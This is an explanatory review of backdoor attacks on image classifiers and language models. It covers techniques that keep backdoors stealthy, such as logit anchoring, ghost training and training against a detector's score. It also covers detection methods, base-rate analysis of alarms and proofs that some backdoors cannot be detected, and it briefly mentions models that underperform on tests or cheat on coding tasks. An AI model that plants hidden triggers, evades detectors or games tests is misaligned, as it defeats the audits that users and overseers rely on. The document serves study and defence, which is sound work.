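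A backdoor can in principle have no side effects on clean inputs. The model would check for a trigger that never occurs in clean data and otherwise compute exactly what the reference model computes. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that an attacker who controls the training can even plant provably undetectable backdoors. The side effects of real attacks therefore come from limited data and imperfect training, or from triggers that also occur in clean inputs.

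### What "close" leaves out

Which side effects remain depends on what the attacker keeps close.

| Kept close to the reference | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Accuracy on single classes, individual answers, confidence |
| Output probabilities on clean inputs | Internal activations that a new head would read, and outputs on unfamiliar inputs |
| Internal activations on clean inputs | The trigger's effect on other tasks |
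| Weights | Any output that is very sensitive to the weights that did move |

The constraint applies to every input outside $T$, but an attacker can train on only a sample of them. That sample usually lacks triggered inputs from other tasks, so backdoor complications can still occur.

The reference model is usually the one the attacker started from, not a matched clean control. Keeping the backdoored model close to it limits ordinary fine-tuning drift as well as damage from the poison, so the backdoored model could end up closer to the original than a model fine-tuned without poison.

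### Matching a clean model's outputs

In their work on better consistency, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called logit anchoring. The attacker starts from a clean model and adds a penalty for every change in its raw class scores, or logits, $s_i$ on clean examples. For small changes, the penalty also limits how far the probabilities can move:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)\lesssim\tfrac12\sum_i(s_i^*-s_i)^2$$

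Here $p$ and $p^*$ are the clean and backdoored models' probabilities, and $s_i^*$ are the backdoored model's logits. The penalty is stricter than necessary because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the main tests, the attacker had only 640 images or 64 sentences. Consistency is the correlation between the backdoored model's right and wrong answers and the clean model's.

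| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Consistency | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (clean model 94.72%) | Ordinary poisoning | 93.58% | 0.697 | 97.63% |
| | Anchoring | 94.41% | 0.859 | 97.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (78.79%) | Ordinary poisoning | 75.90% | 0.775 | 96.30% |
| | Anchoring | 78.30% | 0.916 | 94.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet (66.27%) | Ordinary poisoning | 53.39% | 0.705 | 90.05% |
| | Anchoring | 55.42% | 0.741 | 88.39% |
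| Film reviews (93.59%) | Ordinary poisoning | 78.91% | 0.350 | 99.96% |
| | Anchoring | 84.85% | 0.470 | 99.88% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, anchoring recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced attack success by at most 2.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy stayed 11 points below the clean model's. That dataset has 200 classes, so the attacker's 640 images provide only about three per class, and anchoring can preserve the model's outputs only on inputs similar to those images. The remaining loss looks more like a result of too little data than an unavoidable effect of the backdoor. Tuning the clean model on the same images without poison might also have lowered its accuracy, but the comparison did not include that control.

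With the full CIFAR-10 training set, anchoring raised consistency from 0.739 to 0.822, and accuracy and attack success were about the same as with ordinary poisoning.

An attacker who measured only accuracy could miss the benefit of anchoring. Zhang and colleagues also trained the backdoored network to copy the outputs of a different clean network. Its accuracy was 94.52%, slightly higher than with anchoring, but its consistency with the original network was only 0.742.

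Matching internal activations in addition to logits was less effective than anchoring the logits alone. Two versions that penalized changes throughout the network reached consistencies of 0.702 and 0.773. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty on every layer interferes with learning the backdoor, so the attacker has to use a weaker penalty. Anchoring the logits has a milder form of the same trade-off, since attack success also fell when the penalty was too large.

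### Changing few weights

Another approach is to limit changes to the weights in the hope of preserving behavior. In the 640-image CIFAR-10 test, a penalty on the size of the weight changes cut the distance the weights moved from 1.51 to 0.88, but consistency rose only from 0.697 to 0.729, and attack success fell by about 4 points. With the full training set, the anchored network's weights moved slightly farther than those of the ordinarily poisoned network, but its answers stayed closer to the original's. Distance in the weights is therefore a poor guide to side effects, because some weight changes barely affect a network's outputs while others affect them strongly.

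Changing only a small share of the weights, as in *Neural Network Surgery*, did better than limiting the distance. On CIFAR-10, it raised consistency to 0.752 with no loss of attack success. On film reviews, it nearly matched anchoring in accuracy and consistency and kept the output probabilities closer to the clean model's.

The number of weights an attack must change depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results in which the attack changed at most one weight in 100,000 on CIFAR-10 and about one in 10,000 for text classification, but a quarter of the weights for dialogue. Even a small edit can do a lot of harm if the network depends on those weights, as happened when compact image networks lost a path of channels.

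### Training on other tasks

These methods put no limit on what the trigger does when someone reuses the model for another task. The complication-reducing method in *The Ripple Effect* does. The attacker collects datasets for several other tasks, adds the trigger to their texts without changing the labels, and trains on them alongside the attacked task:

$$\mathcal L=w\,L_{\text{backdoor}}+\frac{1-w}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}L_c$$

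$C$ is the set of other tasks, each with its own output head, and $w$ is the weight given to the backdoor. The correctly labeled texts narrow the backdoor, much as near-misses narrow a trigger phrase. They teach the encoder that "Trump" should change its answer about a film review but not about an encyclopedia entry.

Zhang and colleagues trained with four other tasks and tested the encoders on ten more. For sentiment backdoors triggered by "Trump", they tested 80 combinations of task, encoder and payload. The KL divergence between the label distributions on triggered and clean texts was below 0.1 in 72 combinations with the method, compared with 16 without it. That threshold is fairly lenient, because on a task with two equally common labels it allows one label's share to rise from 50% to 72%. But with the method, 49 of the 80 were below 0.01, which allows a rise only to 57%.

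The method worked less well for backdoors planted on news topics. In 44 of 160 combinations the divergence stayed above 0.1, and in six it went up. One T5 model's divergence fell only from 1.72 to 1.16.

Attack success on film reviews fell by less than half a point. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points in BERT, BART and T5, but by 2.1 and 4.4 points in the two GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 losses probably aren't inherent to the method, because accuracy rose slightly in the two models with over a billion parameters.

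The method also needs more poisoned data. In one test with a 3% poison rate, the model classified 50% of triggered reviews as negative, no more than if it had ignored the trigger, since half the reviews were negative anyway. At 5%, it classified 99% as negative. The ordinary attack needed only 1% poison. Zhang and colleagues point out that the higher rate matters little to an attacker who trains the model and can choose any poison rate. Raising $w$ enough to make the backdoor work left the divergence nearly unchanged, so the two goals were easy to balance.

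A more serious drawback may be that the backdoor becomes too narrow. The attacker wants it to survive when a user adapts the encoder to a similar task, such as a different set of film reviews. It did in most of the reported cases, with up to 96% of triggered texts getting the attacker's label. But one BART model labeled only 61.5% of triggered reviews "positive", when half were already positive. Another labeled 31% of triggered news articles "Sports", when about 25% were about sports. The extra training may be the cause, because it teaches the encoder to ignore the trigger on other tasks without showing it how different a task has to be. These results have no comparison without that training, however, so they can't confirm this.

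The follow-up study *Backdoor Complications* develops the same idea into a method called the Complication-Suppressed Backdoor Attack (CSBA), which also trains on auxiliary datasets. The study reports that CSBA suppressed complications on tasks the attacker had not used, with near-perfect attack success.

### Ghost training

Hughes and colleagues tried a stricter version of output matching on chat models, which they call "ghost" training. Triggered examples teach the payload in the usual way. On clean examples, the model has to match a frozen copy of the original in both its internal activations and its output probabilities:

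$$\mathcal L=\alpha L_{\text{payload}}(x_{\text{triggered}})+\beta\,\lVert h-h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,D_{KL}(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' activations on clean inputs, $D_{KL}$ compares their outputs, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. They tested four models with sentiment and refusal backdoors and two kinds of trigger, the token "pls" and names for Joe Biden. The table compares success rates with those of the strongest ordinary backdoor they report for each model. That backdoor may have used a different trigger or poison rate.

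| Model size | Sentiment, ordinary | Sentiment, ghost | Refusal, ordinary | Refusal, ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 83% | 79–93% | 38% | At most 28% |
| 4 billion | 85% | 79–93% | 22% | 28% with "pls" |
| 7 billion | 5% | 67% (names), 4% ("pls") | 64% | At most 28% |
| 8 billion | 71% | 0–1% | 82% | 0–1% |

Sentiment backdoors worked well in the two smallest models. Success averaged about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ghost training with the names did far better than any ordinary sentiment backdoor, so the constraint doesn't always make a backdoor harder to plant.

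Ghost training mostly failed to plant backdoors that switch off refusals. Success averaged about 9% across the eight runs, against about 39% for ordinary runs with the same poison rate and number of clean harmful requests. With the Biden names, success was only 1% to 5%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that matching the original model on clean inputs conflicts with the internal change needed to switch off refusals. Their sentiment results fit this explanation, since three of the models learned to recognize the same names under ghost training when the payload was a negative tone.

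The drop from 39% to 9% probably overstates the conflict, because two of the eight ghost runs were in the 8-billion-parameter model, which had broken down completely. Without them, the ghost average is about 12%. The ordinary average may also include two runs in that model. If they scored the 72% to 82% that Hughes and colleagues give for strong refusal backdoors, removing them lowers the ordinary average to about 26%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best ghost refusal backdoor did no worse than the best ordinary one.

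The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell to 23% on ARC and 25% on HellaSwag, compared with about 55% and 78% for a matched clean control. Most questions on these tests have four options, so the model was doing no better than guessing, which is worse than the rough halving of utility that Hughes and colleagues describe. They used the same training settings that had worked for the smaller models and think these made the larger one unstable. This suggests a tuning problem rather than an inherent limit, but they didn't show that other settings would fix it.

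Ghost training also roughly doubles the computing resources the attacker needs, because the attacker must keep two models in memory at once. The benefit is less clear, because the experiment measured attack success and benchmark scores but not the shift in clean activations that the method was meant to remove. The 3% false-trigger rate is no better than the 1% to 3% rate of the strongest ordinary sentiment backdoors.

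### When the trigger is already in clean data

Clean-image poisoning changes only the labels. The attacker, who might be a worker hired to label photographs, picks a natural feature, such as a background color, and assigns the target label to some of the images that have it. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the feature to a new image.

This attack has an inherent side effect, because some ordinary test images also have the feature. If the attacker relabels the 5% of training images in which the feature is strongest, about 5% of new images will have it just as strongly, and the network may misclassify them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, report that earlier methods often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy, on average across six datasets, to exceed 50% attack success.

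Their own method uses a generative network to find a feature that is easy to recognize but unrelated to the classes, which lets the attacker relabel far fewer images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reached over 90% attack success with a loss of less than half a point. At the lowest poison rate, 0.1%, the average loss was 0.2 points and no class lost more than 0.5. But the backdoor can be weaker at that rate. Attack success was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.7% on CIFAR-100 at a 1% poison rate.

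A bound that Xu and colleagues prove helps to explain why some loss tends to remain:

$$\text{ASR}\ge 1-\delta-\epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of real images like the relabeled ones that the network does not put in the target class, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the attacker's altered images differ from those real ones. The bound guarantees a high success rate only if $\delta$ is small, meaning the network misclassifies nearly all clean images of that kind. A better feature makes such images rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The bound is only a minimum, so an attack can succeed more often than it guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the network learned to respond to the generated trigger before it had learned the relabeled training images.

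The trade-off also appeared on a harder task, listing every kind of object in a photograph. On one dataset, an earlier method succeeded 87.5% of the time, but the network's average precision on the source class was 74.8%. With the new method, average precision was 93.5%, but the attack succeeded only 67.5% of the time.

This design also requires more of the attacker, who has to see at least part of the training data, train the generative network, and digitally alter each image with knowledge of its true class. An attacker who uses a sticker on a stop sign as the trigger needs none of this at the moment of attack.

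### Hard to detect or hard to remove

A backdoor that leaves few traces may also be easy to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured detectability and robustness to removal in image classifiers while varying the number of poisoned images. Their detectability score is the chance that their detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robustness is the attack success that remains after a defender repairs the network while giving up at most 2 percentage points of clean accuracy.

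On CIFAR-10, a backdoor planted with 5 poisoned images worked 69% of the time and had a detectability of 0.56. With 20 images, it worked 99% of the time and had a detectability of 0.80. Using more poisoned images also made the backdoor harder to remove. Repairing the model lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point with 10 poisoned images and by nearly 2 points with 2,000.

Once the attack worked almost every time, an attacker could make it more robust with little increase in detectability. Even so, Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method cut the success of all six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set. They found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and hard to detect.

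An attacker who controls the training can largely escape the trade-off between surviving repair and avoiding detection. Lukas and Kerschbaum confined the backdoor to a small, random subset of the weights, and it kept at least 75% of its success after repair, with a detectability of at most 0.66. The trigger explains part of this result, since ordinary poisoning with the same kind of trigger was already hard to detect (0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet). But repair almost completely removed those ordinary backdoors, so confining the backdoor to a few weights seems to have helped it survive repair without making it easier to find. Controlling the training probably helps because an attacker who only poisons data can't choose which weights store what the network learns.

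Anchoring also seems to help with both goals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on clean images removed the backdoor completely from a network trained from scratch, partly from one made by ordinary tuning, and not at all from an anchored one. A stronger repair method removed it almost completely from all three.

Training a language model harder on poisoned data may not make the backdoor easier to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that backdoors were significantly harder to detect when planted with either more aggressive or more conservative training than usual. If aggressive training also makes backdoors harder to remove, it could help an attacker avoid both detection and removal.

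## Whether side effects can reveal a backdoor

A defender who wants to recognize a backdoored model by its side effects relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Planting a backdoor changes something the defender can observe.
2. The change is larger than the normal variation between models.
3. Harmless training doesn't produce the same change.
4. The attacker can't cheaply remove it.

A defender who relies on side effects will miss backdoored models if the backdoor causes no visible change or the attacker can remove that change. The defender will also flag clean models if normal variation or harmless training can produce the same change.

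### Test scores alone

Test accuracy is the easiest side effect to observe, but it rarely exposes a backdoor. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained 180 poisoned networks, using three architectures, four triggers and two datasets, with each class in turn as the target. They replaced 10% of the target class's training images with triggered images from other classes. Several combinations of network and trigger had average attack success rates above 60%. The choice of trigger strongly affected attack success but had very little effect on accuracy, and the networks scored about the same on a clean validation set as on a poisoned one. They concluded that poisoned models are hard to detect from their performance alone.

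The similar scores on the two validation sets are weak support for this. In the poisoned set of flower photographs, only about 2% of the images carried a trigger, so they could hardly have moved the score by more than 2 points. The retraining experiment is better evidence. A short period of training on clean images sharply reduced attack success but left accuracy about the same, so a defender who saw only the accuracy could not have told whether a network still had a working backdoor.

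The result is similar for language models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that make a model biased about a chosen topic. The attacker is the model's own developer, who can poison as much of the training data as they like. The attacks largely preserved the models' scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier. Das and colleagues assume that a potential user will check a standard benchmark like this, but the attacker can check the same benchmark before releasing the model.

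### What worked in the TrojAI program

TrojAI, the US intelligence research program whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, tested detectors in a series of competitive rounds. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. Two approaches emerged:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the defender had a reference set of other models to learn from. It became less effective as models grew.
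- **Trigger inversion** searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in later rounds with larger models.

Only weight analysis relies on a side effect in the strict sense. Trigger inversion searches for the backdoor itself, so it can work even if the model behaves perfectly on clean inputs.

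Many backdoor detectors coped well with new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Such detectors may have learned to recognize a particular training setup instead of a backdoor. Natural weaknesses in clean models also caused false alarms.

Some of the best results may also depend on the backdoors being strong. One of the language-model rounds included only backdoored models with an attack success rate above 95%, and the best detectors from four teams separated these perfectly from clean models. When the organizers tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered most detectors' scores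 only slightly. But a weaker backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

TrojAI also tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could recognize when a backdoor was active. For the median backdoor, the best probe had a 99.3% chance of scoring a random triggered input above a random clean one, and the signal usually appeared by the fourth layer. But training these probes required triggered examples, so the results don't show that a defender could use them to find an unknown backdoor.

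Reese and colleagues write that, for today's largest language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The program itself did not test models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Trying one token at a time

The token search that Hughes and colleagues ran on ToxScreen's models can also find triggers if the defender ranks the candidates by how often each one produces the unwanted behavior. Across 28 combinations of model, attack objective and trigger type, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Each search had about 24,000 candidates, so chance can't explain these rankings.

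A real defender would have a harder search than Hughes and colleagues, who added the planted trigger to their list of candidates. A defender could feasibly try every one-token trigger, but even a vocabulary as small as the one in Khilar's experiments gives 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and a topic trigger such as Elon Musk isn't a fixed phrase.

Ranking first also means little unless a token clearly outscores the other candidates, because some token will rank first even in a clean model. The planted trigger ranked first in the Qwen3-4B model that labels harmful prompts "safe", but nearly all random tokens had the same effect. In a Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor, so many other tokens worked that the trigger ranked 345th.

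These failures can still help the defender. Hughes and colleagues treat broad susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning sign even when the search doesn't find the trigger.

They also suggest using shifts in TruthfulQA scores as a warning. But they measured those shifts against a matched clean control, and they assume the defender has no trusted reference model. A defender who sees a score of 55% can't tell whether it would have been 45% or 55% without the poison.

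### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

When many tokens produce the unwanted behavior, the defender needs a way to pick out the planted one. Hughes and colleagues propose a curvature measure for this. It starts with a number $B$, read from the model's activations, that shows how strongly the model's refusal mechanism is engaged. $B$ depends on both the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$. The measure is the size of the mixed second derivative:

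$$\sigma_1=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with token } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

The coupling mentioned earlier, $\sigma_1$, measures how much a small change in the input can alter the way refusal depends on the weights. The ratio $\rho$ is how much of this coupling remains after adding a token.

A toy model shows why this might separate triggers from jailbreaks. Suppose the model has one weight and one input, and refuses whenever $B$ is above 3:

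$$B=\max(0,\ \theta x-s)$$

Here $s$ is the amount by which an added token suppresses refusal. If $\theta x=5$, then:

| Added token | $s$ | $B$ | Model's response | $\sigma_1$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | Refuses | 1 | – |
| Ordinary jailbreak | 3 | 2 | Complies | 1 | 1 |
| Planted trigger | 8 | 0 | Complies | 0 | 0 |

The jailbreak token and the trigger token both make the model comply. The jailbreak only weakens refusal, so $B$ still responds to changes in the input and the weight. The trigger suppresses refusal completely, so small changes in either no longer affect $B$.

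The pattern was similar in real models, though less clear-cut. Among tokens that succeeded at least 30% of the time, Hughes and colleagues discarded those with $\rho$ above 0.80. This removed most of the other tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. They also report in their forum post that a vocabulary scan using curvature recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while the gradient-based searches never did.

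The separation may be less reliable than it looks. The plot shows only the average of each model's planted triggers, so individual triggers could fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. The methods section sets the cutoff at 0.70 but the results use 0.80, so a fixed value is worth testing on new models. The plot also includes only backdoored models, and a defender using the measure as a detector would need to know how often a clean model contains a token with high success and low $\rho$.

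The defender must also know which behavior to measure, such as refusal. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a search for every behavior that depends on some phrase would produce many false alarms. For example, a normal model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is harmless.

### Scanners that don't need to know the behavior

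Some recent scanners try to avoid this requirement, including one that uses the side effect of memorization. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. If a defender gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, the model may respond with fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

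The scanner then scores short strings from these fragments, looking for ones that hold the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output almost completely predictable. Partial triggers often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. It needs no clean reference model and no further training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models whose payload was a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the payload was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

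Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best on fixed outputs and recommends it as only one part of a defense. The method also depends on how well the model memorized the poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested it on its own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorization.

Their own method requires a public model that the defender assumes is clean, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or payload. The defender trains this "anchor" to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

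Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight planted backdoors using 518 groups of ten prompts. Groups related to the trigger ranked much higher than chance for every backdoor. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may only have prompts that come close to it, and these stood out much less. Near-misses stood out by 3.7 standard deviations for the Harry Potter backdoor and by 0.5 for one that responds to racist prompts. The researchers also deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable when the trigger is a common subject, but less so when it is a random string.

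*BackFlush* (2026) relies on another possible side effect, that a backdoored model learns a new backdoor faster than a clean one does. The defender invents a backdoor, makes examples of it, and compares how well the suspect model and a clean baseline already predict the outputs it should trigger. An unusually low loss for the suspect model suggests that it contains a backdoor.

The most direct method would be to ask the model whether it has been modified. Hughes and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the right questions can draw confessions from some compromised models. To rely on this, a defender would have to know how often clean models produce false confessions. An attacker could also add denials to the training data.

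### Innocent explanations

Many of these signals can come from harmless training. Weak refusals or low benchmark scores may come from careless development, and a small patch that fools an image classifier may be a natural backdoor that no one planted. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave a recognizable trace in a model's activations, even on unrelated text.

The comparison in *BackFlush* is vulnerable to this too. If the invented backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, any model with weak refusals will assign the desired outputs a higher probability than a cautious baseline would. A fair test would include suspect models fine-tuned on similar data without poison.

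Haselhorst and colleagues' method responds to several kinds of hidden behavior. Besides backdoors, they used it to look for political censorship, deliberate underperformance on tests and cheating on coding tasks. This helps a defender who wants to find anything unusual, but it means a high score isn't specific evidence of a backdoor. Someone still has to read the highest-scoring prompts and work out what the model is doing.

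Researchers can test a detector for such mistakes by running it on clean models with many different training histories. The matched controls in ToxScreen are a good start. A detector trained with only untouched base models as its clean examples may have learned to recognize fine-tuning rather than backdoors.

### When the attacker knows the test

Khilar gives the clearest example of an attacker removing a signal with little downside. The detector uses a fine-tuned model's weights to score every token in the vocabulary, without running the model. On ordinary backdoors, it could rank one of the trigger's tokens first. Khilar then added the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty. The detector failed on both models at every penalty strength, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change.

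The weights still contained traces of the trigger. The detector examines several places in the model and uses the highest score it finds. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A defender could look for a better way to combine the scores, but the attacker could then train against that too.

Other attempts to hide a backdoor had drawbacks. Suppressing the maximum-margin signal in image classifiers took far more computing time and came with lower clean accuracy, and ghost training mostly failed to plant refusal backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who adds a penalty to keep the backdoored model's activations close to the anchor's on near-misses and ordinary prompts. They report that this couldn't hide the backdoor from their method without weakening the backdoor.

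Some signals may be harder for an attacker to remove than others because of what they measure. An attacker can try to remove any change that the backdoor doesn't need, such as worse accuracy on one class or a high value of one particular weight statistic. But the model must still behave differently when the trigger appears, so a signal that measures this difference should be harder to remove. However, this signal is clearest on inputs containing the trigger, which the defender doesn't have.

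An attacker can sometimes make a backdoor harder to detect without a special training method. Microsoft's scanner works best when the payload is fixed text, so an attacker can choose a payload that varies, such as insecure code. Keeping a detector secret would help the defender only until attackers find out how it works.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate test can give mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

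- 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the test flags 4,995 of them.

The test flags 5,085 models, but only 90 of them (1.8%) have a backdoor. On a benchmark where half the models are backdoored, about 95% of the models flagged by the same test would have one.

The result depends heavily on the starting rate, which nobody knows for public models. If the defender already had reason to think that 1 in 10 models from some source was backdoored, an alarm would be right two-thirds of the time. A clean result lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, provided its backdoor is no harder to detect than those used to measure the 90% detection rate.

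A second signal helps a lot if it is independent of the first. The table assumes that all signals have the same error rates and that the defender flags a model only when every signal indicates a backdoor.

| Number of signals | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | 24.5% |
| 3 | 73 | 12.5 | 85.4% |

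Each added signal multiplies the odds that a flagged model has a backdoor by 0.90/0.05, or 18. But the defender also misses more backdoors, 19 out of 100 with two signals and 27 with three.

"Independent" means that failing one test doesn't make a clean model more likely to fail the other, and that the same is true of backdoored models. Side effects often won't meet this condition. Careless but harmless fine-tuning could both weaken a model's refusals and shift its TruthfulQA score. If half the clean models that failed the first test also failed the second, about 2,500 clean models would still be flagged, and only 3.1% of the models flagged by both tests would have a backdoor.

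A defender should therefore combine signals that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a weight statistic and a search for triggers. This fits TrojAI's results, in which combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, although their performance on held-out data varied.

Showing that a test has few enough false alarms also takes many clean models. If a single test detects 90% of backdoored models, it can wrongly flag only about 0.09% of clean models for half of its flags to be correct. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's scanner had none on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 50% chance of the same result.

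### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, under standard cryptographic assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. No efficient algorithm without the attacker's secret key can tell a model with such a backdoor from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Which detection methods the proof rules out depends on how much of the model the defender can see.

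#### A defender who can only ask questions

A black-box defender can choose inputs and see the model's answers, but can't inspect its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that this defender can't detect, and their method works on any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

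Suppose a bank buys a model for approving loans. The seller has added a small component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid for that message, the component reverses the model's decision. The seller could hide the signature in unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. An ordinary application will practically never contain a valid signature, so the model otherwise behaves exactly as it would without the component.

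The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). If so, no efficient search can find an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, so a defender cannot find any side effects of the backdoor by testing the model.

Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. But finding the checker would not enable that person to produce a working trigger.

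#### A defender who can read the weights

A white-box defender sees the model's full architecture and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that this defender can't detect, even with the training data, but only for certain simple networks. These networks have one hidden layer of random features, and training adjusts only the final weights that combine them.

The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the features from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the network's answer. Telling these features from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks relies on a different assumption.

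Others can reuse this backdoor more easily than the signature one because its trigger is the same secret vector for every input. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can find the vector by subtraction and use it on any other input.

#### What this doesn't say about poisoning

These theorems show that no test of clean behavior can catch every backdoor, but ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. An attacker who poisons data can't choose the random features or add a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies would probably be detectable, because existing defenses can find statistical traces of poisoned data.

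The white-box result also doesn't cover modern networks, whose training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. A defender can rule out this attack without detecting a backdoor, by supplying the random numbers or making the trainer prove that the numbers were drawn honestly.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn the rule too. The training process must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of examples, labeled as triggered or not, could run the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule too complex for anyone to learn, even though such a rule would stay hidden from defenders.

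Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered lists, the attacker's models recognized the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither side's models did better than guessing, so there was no working backdoor to find.

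The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule from labeled examples, not about detecting a backdoor. A defender who suspects a model usually has no triggered examples. Kaneko also tried to find some with an existing trigger-search method, giving it the payload as its target. When the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, this worked as well as having perfect labels. When the trigger had ten strings, most attempts failed to learn the rule accurately, even with 10,000 examples.
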